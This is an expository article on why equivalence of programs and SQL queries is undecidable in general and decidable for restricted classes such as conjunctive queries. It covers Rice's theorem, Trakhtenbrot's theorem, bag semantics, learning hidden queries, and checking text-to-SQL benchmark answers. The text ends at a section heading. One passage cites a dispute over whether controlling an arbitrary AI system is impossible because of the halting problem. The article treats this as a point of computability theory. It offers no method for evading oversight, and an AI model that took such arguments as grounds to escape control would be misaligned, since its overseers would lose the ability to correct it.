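This verifier uses the length of the text but otherwise only runs the program. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that length is the only useful information the text adds to the outputs when confirming a semantic property of always-halting programs. More exactly, a property is semi-decidable from the text if and only if it is semi-decidable from the outputs together with any upper bound on the length of the shortest program that computes the same function.

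The proof is simplest for a restricted language in which every program halts, the case treated in Hoyrup's *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015). An upper bound on program length leaves a finite list of programs, and at least one of them computes the function in the sealed box. The verifier removes each program whose outputs disagree with those of the box. Meanwhile, it runs the text-reading algorithm on every program in the list and marks those that the algorithm accepts. The verifier accepts once every program has been removed or marked. It can safely do so because a program that computes the function is never removed, so it must have been marked. In a general-purpose language, some programs on the list may never halt and so never produce the output that would remove them. Hoyrup and Rojas avoid this problem with programs that use their own text, as q does.

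The gain has no practical use in Friedberg's example. A program of 100 characters is 800 bits long, so the verifier would need 2⁸⁰² outputs, a number with more than 240 digits. A length bound does not make equivalence semi-decidable either, because no algorithm can compute from the lengths of two programs an upper bound on where their outputs first differ.

All these theorems are about methods that must work on every program and may take unlimited time. In ordinary use, though, reading the source code can save a lot of work. If a program contains the condition x = 5,000, a reader can test that input first, while someone who can only run the program would have to find it by luck or by trying thousands of others.

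### What the theorem leaves possible

Fox points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program and does not concern any particular program. It does not mean, as people sometimes think, that nobody can prove anything about what a program does. Rice had already written that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For a single candidate and a single reference, a correct algorithm trivially exists, since either "always return yes" or "always return no" is right, but it is difficult to know which.

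Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties that depend partly on how a program works. Fox uses this against a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that controlling an arbitrary AI system is impossible because it would require solving the halting problem. If the desired property includes a limit on running time or memory, it is not semantic, because every program has equivalents that are slower or use more memory. The theorem alone therefore doesn't settle whether the property is decidable.

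A property that depends on the source text may still be undecidable for another reason. One example is "has an even number of characters and is equivalent to r". Anyone who could decide this property could also decide equivalence to r, by first adding a space to candidates of odd length.

Equivalence can also be decidable in a restricted language, as it is for polynomials and finite-state machines. The proof needs the program h, which runs an arbitrary program M, and nobody can write h in either of those forms. But equivalence can be undecidable even in a language where every program halts. Computing f_M(t) takes only a loop that simulates M for t steps, so a language can include f_M even if it requires every loop to fix its number of repetitions before it starts. Some other questions do become easier in such languages. Hoyrup gives semantic properties that an algorithm can decide from a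 program's text, although a verifier that can only run the program could not even confirm them.

Finally, the theorem permits a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Frama-C, which analyses C programs, works this way when it checks whether a function can end. Frama-C's *To finish on termination* (2012) explains that a report of non-termination is reliable, whereas a list of possible final values means only that the tool could not rule out an ending. For example, a loop that starts with u = 0 and adds one to u until u² = 17 never ends, because no whole number has the square 17, but Frama-C cannot establish this with its default settings.

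A verifier that always returned "unknown" would never be wrong, so the useful measure is how often a sound verifier reaches a verdict on programs people write. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often that happens, and practical provers settle many cases.

### Does finite memory change the answer?

The variable u in the Frama-C example occupies eight bits. It can take only 256 values and returns to 0 after 255, so trying them all would prove that the loop never ends. More generally, one could object that the theorems may not apply to real programs, because every real computer has finite memory, while the halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory.

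In principle the objection is right. Suppose a program and all the data it uses fit in b bits. The machine then has at most 2ᵇ possible configurations. If it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps without taking in new data, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will loop forever. Running the program for that long therefore decides whether it halts, and doing this with two programs on every input that fits in memory decides whether they are equivalent. Fox notes that for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, a bound on memory likewise gives a bound on running time that is exponential in the memory.

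This procedure is too slow to be useful for all but tiny programs. A function of one 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Testing a function of two such numbers would take more than 10²² years. These figures assume that each run ends almost immediately.

A cleverer method can be much faster on particular programs, as the argument about the square 17 shows, but no method is much faster on all of them. Suppose a checker could take any program and any number T and correctly determine, in fewer than T steps, whether the program halts within 2T steps. We could then write a program w that runs this checker on w's own text and T, then loops forever if the result is "halts" and stops if it is "does not halt". If T is large, w needs fewer than 2T steps to get the result and act on it, so the checker is wrong about w in either case.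 A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take at least T steps, which is half as many as running the program for the full 2T steps.

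## Why is SQL equivalence undecidable when every query halts?

An SQL query without recursion finishes on every database because it can filter, join and count rows but has no loops. Northeastern University's lecture slides on query equivalence note that evaluating a fixed query in relational calculus, the logical core of SQL, takes only polynomial time in the size of the database. Without a loop, such a query can't simulate an arbitrary machine M, even for a limited number of steps, so the halting problem can't be used here as it was for programs.

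The difficulty comes from the infinitely many possible databases. A query cannot run M, but it can check a record of a run stored in a database. M halts exactly when some database contains a correct record that ends with M stopping.

### From SQL to logic

Relational algebra, which the textbook chapter *Formal-Relational Query Languages* calls the basis of SQL, builds queries by selecting rows, selecting columns, combining tables, and taking unions and differences. Edgar Codd proved in 1972 that these operations express the same queries as first-order logic, provided the answers depend only on values in the database. First-order formulas combine statements about table rows with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For tables without missing values, *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) reduces the first-order part of SQL to both relational algebra and first-order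 logic.

A first-order sentence is true or false in each database, and a database in which it is true is called a model of it. Take a table *person* with a column *name* and a table *gift* with the columns *giver* and *receiver*, both filled with names from *person*. Writing G(x, y) for "x gives y a present", consider the sentence

$$\varphi=\forall x\,\exists y\,G(x,y)\;\wedge\;\forall x\,\forall x'\,\forall y\,\big(G(x,y)\wedge G(x',y)\to x=x'\big)\;\wedge\;\exists y\,\forall x\,\neg G(x,y).$$

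No finite model satisfies the sentence "Everyone gives a present, nobody receives presents from two different people, and somebody receives none." If there are n people, their presents go to at least n different people, so everyone receives one.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

It is easy to see why φ has no finite model, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide for every first-order sentence whether it has one. In Suciu's statement of the theorem, this holds whenever the schema has at least one table with two or more columns. If every table has a single column, a sentence with k variables and n tables that has a model also has one with at most (k + 1)·2ⁿ values, so an algorithm can check every possible model up to that size.

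The proof turns each machine M into a sentence φ_M that has a finite model exactly when M halts. Take a machine with a tape of cells that all start at 0. In state A it writes 1, moves right and switches to state B. In state B it writes 1, moves left and halts. Its whole run fits in a small table:

| Time | Tape | Head at cell | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 0 0 | 2 | B |
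| 3 | 1 1 0 | 1 | halt |

In Suciu's version, the database stores this record in several tables. One lists the numbers 1 to 3 in order, and these serve both as times and as cells. Two more list the times and cells at which the tape holds a 0 or a 1. Another gives the position of the head at each time, and each state has a table of the times at which the machine is in it. The sentence φ_M is true if four conditions hold:

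- At each time, every cell holds exactly one symbol, and the machine has one head position and one state.
- At the first time, the tape is blank and the machine is in its starting state.
- At the last time, the machine is in a halting state.
- Each configuration follows from the one before it by one of the machine's rules.

First-order logic can express each of these conditions. The last one compares only neighbouring times. For example, the rule for state A requires the cell under the head to change from 0 to 1, all other cells to stay the same, the head to move one cell to the right and the next state to be B.

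If M halts, the record of its run is a finite model of φ_M. Conversely, we can read a halting run off any finite model of φ_M, one time step after another. If M never halts, a correct record would have no last time step, so no finite database can hold it. An algorithm that decided whether φ_M has a finite model would therefore solve the halting problem.

Suciu then encodes all these tables in a single two-column table, so one such table is enough. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq, A Constructive Approach to Finite Model Theory* (2020) gives a computer-checked proof that starts from an undecidable puzzle about matching strings instead of the halting problem.

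### From sentences to queries

To carry the result over to queries, take a one-column table R and define

$$q_1(x)=R(x)\wedge\varphi,\qquad q_2(x)=R(x)\wedge x\neq x.$$

Since no value differs from itself, q₂ never returns any rows. q₁ returns every row of R if φ is true on the database, and nothing otherwise. The queries therefore differ exactly on databases where φ is true and R has at least one row, so they are equivalent if and only if φ has no finite model with a nonempty R.

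The University of Washington's *Theory of Query Languages* (2012) gives this pair of queries but omits the condition on R. Without it, φ could be the sentence "R is empty", which has finite models even though q₁ and q₂ are equivalent. We can avoid this problem by letting R list all the objects that "for every x" and "there is an x" in φ refer to, as *person* does in the example. Logicians require every model to contain at least one object, so R then has a row in every model of φ, and the queries are equivalent exactly when φ has no finite model.

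SQL has no keyword for "for every", but "everyone gives a present" means the same as "there is nobody who gives no present", which takes two uses of NOT EXISTS. With the sentence about presents, q₁ becomes:

```sql
SELECT name FROM person
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM person x WHERE NOT EXISTS
        (SELECT * FROM gift g WHERE g.giver = x.name))
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM gift g, gift h
        WHERE g.receiver = h.receiver AND g.giver <> h.giver)
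  AND EXISTS (SELECT * FROM person y WHERE NOT EXISTS
        (SELECT * FROM gift g WHERE g.receiver = y.name))
```

The query q₂ is `SELECT name FROM person WHERE name <> name`, which never returns a row. The two queries are equivalent because q₁ never returns a row either. If we drop the last condition of q₁, they are no longer equivalent, and a database with one person who gives herself a present is a counterexample.

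If we use φ_M instead and let R be the table of numbers, q₁ and q₂ are equivalent exactly when M never halts. Equivalence is therefore undecidable for first-order SQL queries, even when one of the two queries always returns nothing. *On the Undecidability of Equivalence Problems for Relational Expressions* (Imielinski and Lipski, 1984) covers such problems for relational algebra.

Rice's theorem does not carry over exactly to relational queries, though the University of Washington's slides compare this situation to it and describe any static analysis of such queries as undecidable. For example, "returns a row on Monday's table" is a semantic property that some queries have and others lack, and we can decide it for any query by running the query on that table, since every query halts.

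### Search without a limit

As with programs that always halt, inequivalence is semi-decidable, because an algorithm can run both queries on all databases in order of size until their results differ.

No computable function of the queries' length bounds the size of the smallest database on which two inequivalent queries return different results. Suciu proves this by showing that if such a function existed, we could decide equivalence by computing the bound and trying every database up to that size, which is impossible because equivalence is undecidable.

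The proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem also shows why counterexamples can be so large. A model of φ_M must contain one number for each moment of the run, so the smallest database on which q₁ returns a row grows with the running time of M. One machine with five states and two symbols has only ten rules but halts after 47,176,870 steps. For this machine, the table of numbers needs more than 47 million rows, and the two tables for the tape together need more than 2 × 10¹⁵ rows.

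People don't write such queries, but smaller versions of the problem do occur. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) mentions two pairs of queries, from the test suite of a bounded search tool, that give different results only on databases with more than a thousand rows.

### Why no proof system covers all equivalent queries

Equivalence of first-order SQL queries is not semi-decidable, for the same reason as with programs that always halt, so no proof system for it is both sound and complete.

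This does not contradict Gödel's completeness theorem, which gives a sound and complete proof system for first-order logic. That theorem concerns sentences that are true in all structures, including infinite ones, whereas a database is always finite. In the queries about presents, if the list of people were infinite, the first could give to the second, the second to the third, and so on. Everyone would give a present, nobody would receive two and the first person would receive none, so q₁ would return the whole list. The two queries are equivalent only because databases are finite, and a proof in ordinary first-order logic cannot use that fact.

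Suciu shows that no list of axioms that an algorithm can generate yields exactly the sentences that are true in all finite structures, so adding the counting argument about presents as an axiom would not be enough.

### What real SQL adds

Real SQL includes the first-order queries, so equivalence remains undecidable in general whatever other features SQL has. Equivalence is decidable for conjunctive queries, which use only joins, equality conditions and a choice of columns, so we can add each feature to them separately to see how it affects decidability.

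Duplicates change what equivalence means, as `SELECT customer` and `SELECT DISTINCT customer` showed, and they make some familiar rewritings unsafe. In an example from *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026), a customer named Jane places one order of $1,000 containing a laptop and a phone. Joining the orders with their items produces two rows for this order, so a query that adds up the order amounts reports $2,000. The extra row would do no harm if only the set of customers' names mattered.

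Equivalence remains decidable for conjunctive queries and for unions of them when duplicates count, according to the overview in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026). But duplicates do make a related problem, containment, undecidable for unions. One query is contained in another if every row of its result occurs at least as often in the other's result.

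SQL equivalence is undecidable even when every query halts because row counts behave like polynomials. If table X has x rows and table Y has y rows, joining them without any condition gives xy rows, and UNION ALL adds the counts of its parts. *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case* (2021) uses table sizes as the unknowns of a polynomial equation. Two polynomials agree on all whole numbers only if they have the same coefficients, which is easy to check. But no algorithm can determine, for every pair of polynomials, whether one is always at most as large as the other. For example, 2xy never exceeds x² + y², but comparing their coefficients doesn't show this. Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero report in *Attacking Diophantus* (2026) that whether containment with duplicates is decidable for single conjunctive queries has been an open question for more than thirty years.

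**NULL**, SQL's marker for a missing value, changes which queries are equivalent but adds no undecidability. Aref and colleagues compare three ways to ask for the values in a table R that are not in a table S: NOT IN, NOT EXISTS and EXCEPT. Without NULL, all three are equivalent. If R contains 1 and NULL and S contains only NULL, NOT IN returns nothing, NOT EXISTS returns both rows of R and EXCEPT returns only 1. The results differ because a comparison with NULL evaluates to "unknown" and WHERE keeps only rows whose condition is true, whereas EXCEPT treats two NULLs as the same value.

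*Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* shows how to translate every first-order SQL query with this third truth value into an equivalent one with only true and false. A checker can therefore handle NULL by applying the translation first, although this makes the formulas longer. The third truth value also seldom affects results in practice. Aref and colleagues report that all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-DS, give the same results with two truth values as with three.

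**Integer arithmetic** adds undecidability even to queries on one table, without joins or negation. Take this query on a table *t* with three whole-number columns:

`SELECT a FROM t WHERE a*a*a + b*b*b + c*c*c = 42`

A query that selects the rows where x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 is equivalent to one that always returns nothing, unless three whole numbers satisfy the equation. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three that do in 2019, each with 17 digits. A table with one row containing those numbers is a counterexample to equivalence, but a search over small values would not find it. An algorithm that decided equivalence for all queries of this form would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. *Undecidable problems* (2012) explains that this problem, Hilbert's tenth, is undecidable. The argument assumes exact arithmetic on whole numbers of any size. With 64-bit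 integers, equivalence of these queries is decidable in principle, as it is for programs with finite memory.

Aggregates such as COUNT and SUM do not by themselves make equivalence undecidable. *Equivalences Among Aggregate Queries with Negation* proves that equivalence is decidable for a class of COUNT and SUM queries that can also require certain rows to be absent. *Decidability of Equivalence of Aggregate Count-Distinct Queries* (2015) proves the same for COUNT(DISTINCT …) queries with comparisons such as "less than", provided that another value always lies between any two, as with fractions. The paper leaves the case of whole numbers open.

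But a query that compares counts with each other can express polynomial equations about table sizes, which brings back Hilbert's tenth problem. Consider:

`SELECT 1 FROM Y WHERE (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM X a, X b) = 61 * (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Y a, Y b) + 1`

This query returns a row only if Y is not empty and x² = 61y² + 1. The smallest solution has 1,766,319,049 rows in X and 226,153,980 rows in Y. On every smaller pair of tables, it gives the same result as a query that always returns nothing.

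**Keys and other constraints** change the meaning of equivalence by excluding some databases, so more pairs of queries become equivalent. For first-order queries they add no new difficulty in principle, because a key or foreign key is itself a first-order sentence that we can add to both queries as a condition. (A foreign key requires that each value in one column also occurs as a key in another table.) For conjunctive queries, however, constraints can add undecidability. Compare these two:

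- `SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders`
- `SELECT DISTINCT o.customer FROM orders o JOIN members m ON o.customer = m.name`

If no customer is NULL, the two queries are equivalent exactly when the declared constraints guarantee that every customer is a member. A similar pair tests whether the constraints guarantee another key. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore decide which constraints follow from others. That problem is undecidable even if all the constraints are keys and foreign keys, according to a University of Edinburgh handout. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that equivalence remains decidable for a large class of conjunctive queries if the foreign keys do not form a cycle.

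When a query uses **ORDER BY with LIMIT** and rows tie for the last place, the database does not determine the result, so the definition of equivalence no longer applies. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such queries from its equivalence checker. If the sorted column has no repeated values, the definition still applies, but LIMIT makes checking harder. The paper replaces LIMIT with a condition that counts, for each row, how many rows have a larger value. A limit of three keeps the rows for which this count is below three.

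ORDER BY without LIMIT makes the result a list, so two queries that return the same rows in different orders are not equivalent. No algorithm can always determine whether two rows can tie on the sort key, because the rows to be sorted may come from a subquery such as q₁, which returns rows only if some machine halts.

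## For which queries can equivalence be decided, and when do a few runs settle it?

The queries that check the record of a machine's run need NOT EXISTS. Conjunctive queries can't use NOT EXISTS, UNION, aggregates or arithmetic. To decide whether two conjunctive queries are equivalent, it is enough to run each once on a database of a few rows. Chaudhuri and Vardi note in *Optimization of Real Conjunctive Queries* (1993) that many queries that arise in practice are conjunctive.

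### Conjunctive queries

In SQL, a conjunctive query has the form

`SELECT DISTINCT columns FROM tables WHERE equalities`

with AND between the equalities. DISTINCT turns the result into a set, and the case without it comes later in this section. Logicians write the same query as a rule:

$$q(\bar x)\leftarrow R_1(\bar u_1),\,\dots,\,R_n(\bar u_n)$$

Each condition Rᵢ(ūᵢ) names a table and has one variable for each of that table's columns. The list x̄ contains the output variables, each of which must occur in some condition. A row belongs to the result on a database D if we can assign values to all the variables so that every condition becomes a row of D and x̄ becomes that row. We express an SQL equality between two columns by using the same variable for both.

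Take the *gift* table again, with G(x, y) for "x gives y a present". This query asks who gave a present to somebody who also gave one:

`SELECT DISTINCT a.giver FROM gift a, gift b WHERE a.receiver = b.giver`

As a rule, it is q₁(x) ← G(x, y), G(y, z). A model might instead write

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT a.giver
FROM gift a, gift b, gift c, gift d
WHERE a.receiver = b.giver AND a.giver = c.giver
  AND c.receiver = d.receiver
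```

which is q₂(x) ← G(x, y), G(y, z), G(x, u), G(v, u). It seems to ask for more, namely that x also gave a present to some u who received one from some v.

### The canonical database

We can turn any conjunctive query into a small database by treating each variable as a value and each condition as a row. This is its canonical database. For q₁ and q₂, the *gift* tables are:

| D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|
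| (x, y) | (x, y) |
| (y, z) | (y, z) |
| | (x, u) |
| | (v, u) |

If a query mentions a constant such as 'Ana', the constant goes into the canonical database as itself.

Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that this one database decides containment. Under set semantics, q₁ is contained in q₂ if every row that q₁ returns on any database is also in the result of q₂. Their theorem states:

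> q₁ is contained in q₂ if and only if q₂ returns the output row of q₁ on the canonical database of q₁.

q₁ returns its output row on its own canonical database, because each variable can stand for itself. If q₁ is contained in q₂, then q₂ must return that row too.

For the other direction, suppose q₂ returns the output row of q₁ on D₁. Then there is a map h, called a homomorphism, that sends each variable of q₂ to a variable of q₁, every condition of q₂ to a condition of q₁, and the output of q₂ to the output of q₁. Now take any database D and any row d that q₁ returns on it. Some assignment g sends every condition of q₁ to a row of D and the output of q₁ to d. Applying h and then g sends every condition of q₂ to a row of D and the output of q₂ to d, so q₂ returns d as well.

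Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other, so two runs are enough. On D₂, q₁ returns x, because x gives to y and y gives to z. On D₁, q₂ also returns x, with u matched to y and v matched to x. The queries are therefore equivalent, and the last two conditions of q₂ are redundant.

The query q₃(x) ← G(x, y), G(y, z), G(z, w) requires a chain of three presents. On the canonical database of q₃, q₁ returns x, so q₃ is contained in q₁. But D₁ has no chain of three, so q₃ returns nothing there. D₁, which has only two rows, is therefore a counterexample to the equivalence of q₁ and q₃.

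A verifier that runs both queries on both canonical databases and compares the results is thus always right about conjunctive queries under set semantics. The altered-program argument fails here because a conjunctive query cannot behave differently when a table exceeds 1,000 rows. Restricting the queries to this class makes a few runs sufficient, as bounding the degree does for polynomials.

The theorem also makes it possible to check equivalence by comparing the texts of queries. Suciu describes a procedure that removes conditions one at a time as long as the query stays equivalent to the original. Every order of removal leads to the same shortest query, up to the names of the variables. For q₂, the procedure removes G(v, u) and G(x, u), which gives q₁. Two conjunctive queries are equivalent exactly when their shortest forms match after renaming the variables.

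### What the check costs

The theorem reduces the test from infinitely many databases to two, but running the queries on them can be slow. Deciding containment and deciding equivalence are both NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed homomorphism, but a fast method for always finding one would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm always solves an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the input.

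The proof in Northeastern University's slides uses the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours always differ. A map, for example, can be turned into a query with one variable per country and one condition per shared border. The query runs on a table with six rows, one for each ordered pair of different colours among red, green and blue, and finds an assignment exactly when three colours are enough for the map. This table is the canonical database of a conjunctive query, so an algorithm for containment would also solve the colouring problem.

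Maps with hundreds of countries make large queries, and people seldom write queries that large. The textbook chapter *Static Analysis and Optimization* stresses that the problem is NP-complete in the size of the queries, not the number of rows in the real database. For this reason, Chaudhuri and Vardi call the suggestion that containment is intractable "somewhat misleading". If two queries each join six tables, each canonical database has six rows. Trying every way to match six conditions to six rows takes only 6⁶ = 46,656 attempts, and a database system would need far fewer.

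A short SQL query can expand into a very large one. Following a pattern from Suciu's slides, suppose a first view contains the pairs in *gift*, and each later view contains all pairs from the previous view plus any pairs connected by two steps in it. The second view covers chains of one or two gifts, the third up to four, and the eleventh up to 1,024. These eleven short definitions are equivalent to a union of 1,024 different conjunctive queries.

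### Unions, comparisons and negation

Nearly the same method works for unions under set semantics. A union of conjunctive queries Q is contained in another union Q′ exactly when each part of Q is contained in some part of Q′. We check this by running Q′ on the canonical database of each part of Q. If Q′ returns the expected row, one of its parts must have returned it. Testing the equivalence of two unions of three parts each therefore takes six databases, and the problem remains NP-complete. The method also covers conditions with OR, since we can split them into a union.

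Comparisons such as "less than" require more databases. Let R(x, y) mean that a price changed from x to y, and consider:

- A: there are changes R(x, y) and R(y, z) with x < z.
- B: there is a change R(u, v) with u < v.

If a price moves from x to y and then to z, and z is higher than x, at least one of the two steps is a rise, so A is contained in B. But no single homomorphism shows this, because sometimes only the first step is a rise and sometimes only the second. The canonical database of A has the rows (x, y) and (y, z), which don't determine whether y is above or below x.

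The remedy is to try every order of the variables, including ties. Five orders are compatible with x < z. For y < x < z, setting x, y and z to 2, 1 and 3 gives the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and B finds its rise in the second row. For x < z < y, the rows are (1, 3) and (3, 2), and B finds its rise in the first. B also succeeds in the other three cases, so the containment holds.

Containment remains decidable, but the number of orders grows quickly. Three variables can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, five in 541 and ten in more than 100 million. Suciu places the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP, because for every order there must be a suitable assignment. Containment with ≠ conditions is at the same level.

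When queries use negation, whether equivalence is decidable depends on what the negation excludes. The query "x gave y a present and y gave x none" excludes one particular row. Equivalence is decidable if queries exclude only such rows and every variable in those rows is bound elsewhere in the query. Badia and colleagues report that the problem is again at the second level if the number of columns per table has a fixed limit, and much harder without one. The query "x gave y a present and y gave nobody any" excludes infinitely many possible rows at once, and according to Suciu, containment is undecidable once queries can do this. Equivalence is then undecidable too, because a query A is contained in B exactly when A is equivalent to "A and B".

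### When copies count

Without DISTINCT, an SQL query returns one copy of a row for each assignment that produces it, provided that the stored tables contain no repeated rows. Consider:

- a(x) ← G(x, y), G(x, z)
- b(x) ← G(x, y)

Queries a and b both return the people who gave a present, and they are equivalent as sets, since z can take the same value as y. Suppose Ana gave presents to three people. In b, y can be any of the three, so Ana appears three times. In a, y and z can each be any of the three, so she appears 3 × 3 = 9 times.

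Likewise, on D₂, q₁ returns x once and q₂ returns it three times, so the conditions that were redundant for sets now change the result. Counting copies in this way corresponds to an SQL query with COUNT(\*) and GROUP BY (*Bag Query Containment and Information Theory*, 2019), so the results below also apply to a query that counts the joined rows for each giver.

Chaudhuri and Vardi proved that two conjunctive queries are equivalent under bag semantics only if they are identical up to variable names and the order of conditions. They allow stored tables to contain repeated rows, so even repeating a condition can change the result. If *p* contains a row twice, the query p(x) returns it twice, but p(x), p(x) returns it four times. Repeating a condition has no effect if the stored tables have no repeated rows.

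Checking whether two queries match after renaming is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Chaudhuri and Vardi note that this problem is in NP but that nobody has shown it to be NP-hard, so equivalence may be easier to decide when duplicate rows are kept than when they are removed.

A finite number of runs also settles equivalence under bag semantics when the stored tables have no repeated rows and neither query repeats a condition. The proof uses a counting argument that goes back to László Lovász (1967).

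1. Run both queries on D₁ and on every database obtained by deleting some of its rows, and count the copies of the output row of q₁.
2. By adding and subtracting these counts, we can compute how many assignments use every row of D₁. For q₁ there is at least one, in which each variable stands for itself.
3. If the two queries have the same counts on all these databases, q₂ also has an assignment that uses every row of D₁. So q₂ has at least as many conditions as q₁.
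4. The same runs with D₂ show that q₁ has at least as many conditions as q₂, and at least as many variables. The assignment in step 3 must then be a renaming.

A canonical database with six rows yields 2⁶ = 64 databases of this kind, including the empty one and the original.

Containment, the question of whether one query never returns more copies of any row than another, is much harder. Chaudhuri and Vardi first raised the conjunctive case, which was still open in October 2026 according to the overview by Badia and colleagues:

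| Queries | Equivalence as sets | Equivalence with copies | Containment with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | NP-complete | as hard as graph isomorphism | open |
| Unions of conjunctive queries | NP-complete | as hard as graph isomorphism | undecidable |
| Conjunctive with ≠ | second level of the hierarchy | decidable | undecidable |

Even the difficulty of the open case is uncertain. Chaudhuri and Vardi announced that the problem is at least as hard as any at the second level, but Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2025), in *Bag Semantics Query Containment*, note that the proof never appeared. They also report that a small change makes the problem undecidable. The changed problem asks whether one query's count, multiplied by a fixed factor greater than 1, never exceeds the other's, leaving aside certain trivial databases.

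Other work has found decidable cases. Konstantinidis and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for yes-or-no queries in which the query that should return fewer copies is "join-uniform", meaning that when variables outside the output connect several conditions, each of those conditions contains all the variables of its connected group. The other query can be any conjunctive query. *Bag Query Containment and Information Theory* instead requires the other query's conditions to form a tree-like structure. The problem is then equivalent to deciding whether certain inequalities between entropies always hold, and nobody knows whether that is decidable either.

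A verifier of generated SQL can do without an answer, because it needs equivalence and not containment.

### Testing against a hidden query

The canonical-database method needs the text of both queries, but a tester may have only a system that answers the question correctly, or a person who can say which rows belong in the result. The motivating example in *Conjunctive Queries: Unique Characterizations and Exact Learnability* (ten Cate and Dalmau, 2021) is the software that decides when Google shows a panel of facts beside its search results. This software combines queries, hand-written code and machine-learned models, and people would like to write a readable query that reproduces its behaviour.

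Ten Cate and Dalmau define a labelled example as a database, a row, and a label for whether the hidden query returns that row. A set of examples identifies the hidden query if every conjunctive query that fits them all is equivalent to it. Running the hidden query on one database labels every possible row at once.

Suppose a shop has a list of members, M, and a list of newsletter readers, N, and the hidden query asks for people on both: q(x) ← M(x), N(x). Run it on this database, with all other tables empty:

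| Person | Member | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes |

The query returns only Ben, and this single run determines it up to equivalence. Any conjunctive query that returns Ben can't have a condition on any other table, since those tables are empty. If it lacked the condition N(x), it would also return Ana, because Ben could satisfy every condition on the query's other variables. If it lacked M(x), it would also return Chloe for the same reason. So it contains both conditions, and any further ones are redundant.

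Ben's row supplies a positive example and also satisfies the second condition of the query "members, provided that somebody reads the newsletter". If a tester checked Ana's label on a database containing only her, nobody would satisfy that condition, so the query would correctly reject her and pass the test.

Ten Cate and Dalmau show that finitely many examples fix a hidden conjunctive query exactly when it is equivalent to a c-acyclic one. A query can be drawn as a network with a point for each variable and each condition, and a line from a variable to a condition for each time the variable occurs in that condition. The query is c-acyclic if every loop in this network passes through an output variable. The query about the two lists is c-acyclic because its network has no loop, and so is q₁.

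The triangle query asks whether three people gave presents in a circle:

t() ← G(x, y), G(y, z), G(z, x)

The query returns only yes or no, so it has no output variable, and its conditions link x, y and z in a loop. None of these conditions is redundant, so every equivalent query also contains a loop. For any finite set of examples, we can construct a non-equivalent query that fits them all.

Let n be the largest number of people in any example where the answer is no. Suppose there are three very large groups of people. Each person in the first group gives presents to d randomly chosen people in the second. People in the second group give to the third in the same way, and people in the third give to the first. About d³ circles of three arise by chance, however large the groups are, and we delete one present from each circle. If d is large compared with n², and the groups are large enough,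 then with high probability, whenever we pick at least one nth of a group and at least one nth of the next, somebody in the first selection still gives a present to somebody in the second.

Now turn the resulting table into a yes-or-no query s, with a variable for each person and a condition for each present.

- In every example with the answer yes, some a, b and c gave presents in a circle. Sending the first group to a, the second to b and the third to c satisfies every condition, so s also returns yes.
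- Suppose s returned yes on an example with the answer no. Its assignment sends everyone to at most n people, so at least one nth of the first group goes to the same person a. The same holds for the second group with some b and the third with some c. Presents remain between these three subsets, so a gave to b, b to c and c to a. Then t would also return yes, which is a contradiction.
- On the table from which we built s, s returns yes and t returns no, because we deleted a present from every circle.

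So s fits every example but is not equivalent to t. Like the query with the 1,000-row condition, s is an altered query that passes all the tests, but it takes much more effort to build.

The triangle query becomes identifiable if it returns one corner, as in t(x) ← G(x, y), G(y, z), G(z, x). Its only loop then passes through the output variable x, so the query is c-acyclic. The construction of s no longer works because the output must be one particular person, so a whole group can't take the place of x.

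For a c-acyclic query, an algorithm can compute a sufficient set of examples in polynomial time if the schema and the number of output columns are fixed. For such a gold query in a text-to-SQL benchmark, one could therefore prepare tests from the gold query alone that catch every inequivalent conjunctive candidate under set semantics. The gold query's canonical database alone exposes candidates that miss rows, but a candidate that returns extra rows can pass unless the negative examples rule it out.

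Ten Cate and Dalmau also prove that a learner who knows only that the hidden query is c-acyclic can reconstruct it in polynomial time by choosing examples and asking for their labels. For conjunctive queries in general, the learner must also propose queries and have each one confirmed or refuted with a counterexample, which requires somebody who can already decide equivalence to the hidden query.

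Knowing more about the hidden query also helps. If it has at most ten conditions over a given schema, only finitely many different queries are possible, and a finite set of examples separates them all. Ten Cate and Dalmau show that finitely many examples can also identify each query in some infinite classes, including queries whose variables form a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Within that class, finitely many examples identify even the yes-or-no triangle query, but the known procedure for constructing such examples can take longer than any fixed tower of exponentials. *Right-Adjoints for Datalog Programs, and Homomorphism Dualities over Restricted Classes* (ten Cate, Dalmau and Opršal, 2023) extends the analysis to unions of conjunctive queries when the tester knows that the data satisfy certain rules.

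## How many wrong SQL queries pass on a test database, and how are they caught?

Three studies of BIRD used different methods and found that about a fifth of the candidate queries that pass on its test databases are wrong. Two runs settle equivalence for conjunctive queries, but they are not enough for many benchmark queries, which sort, count or exclude rows. To catch wrong queries, evaluators have tried larger sets of test databases, automatic searches for a counterexample, and language models as judges.

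### From matching text to suites of databases

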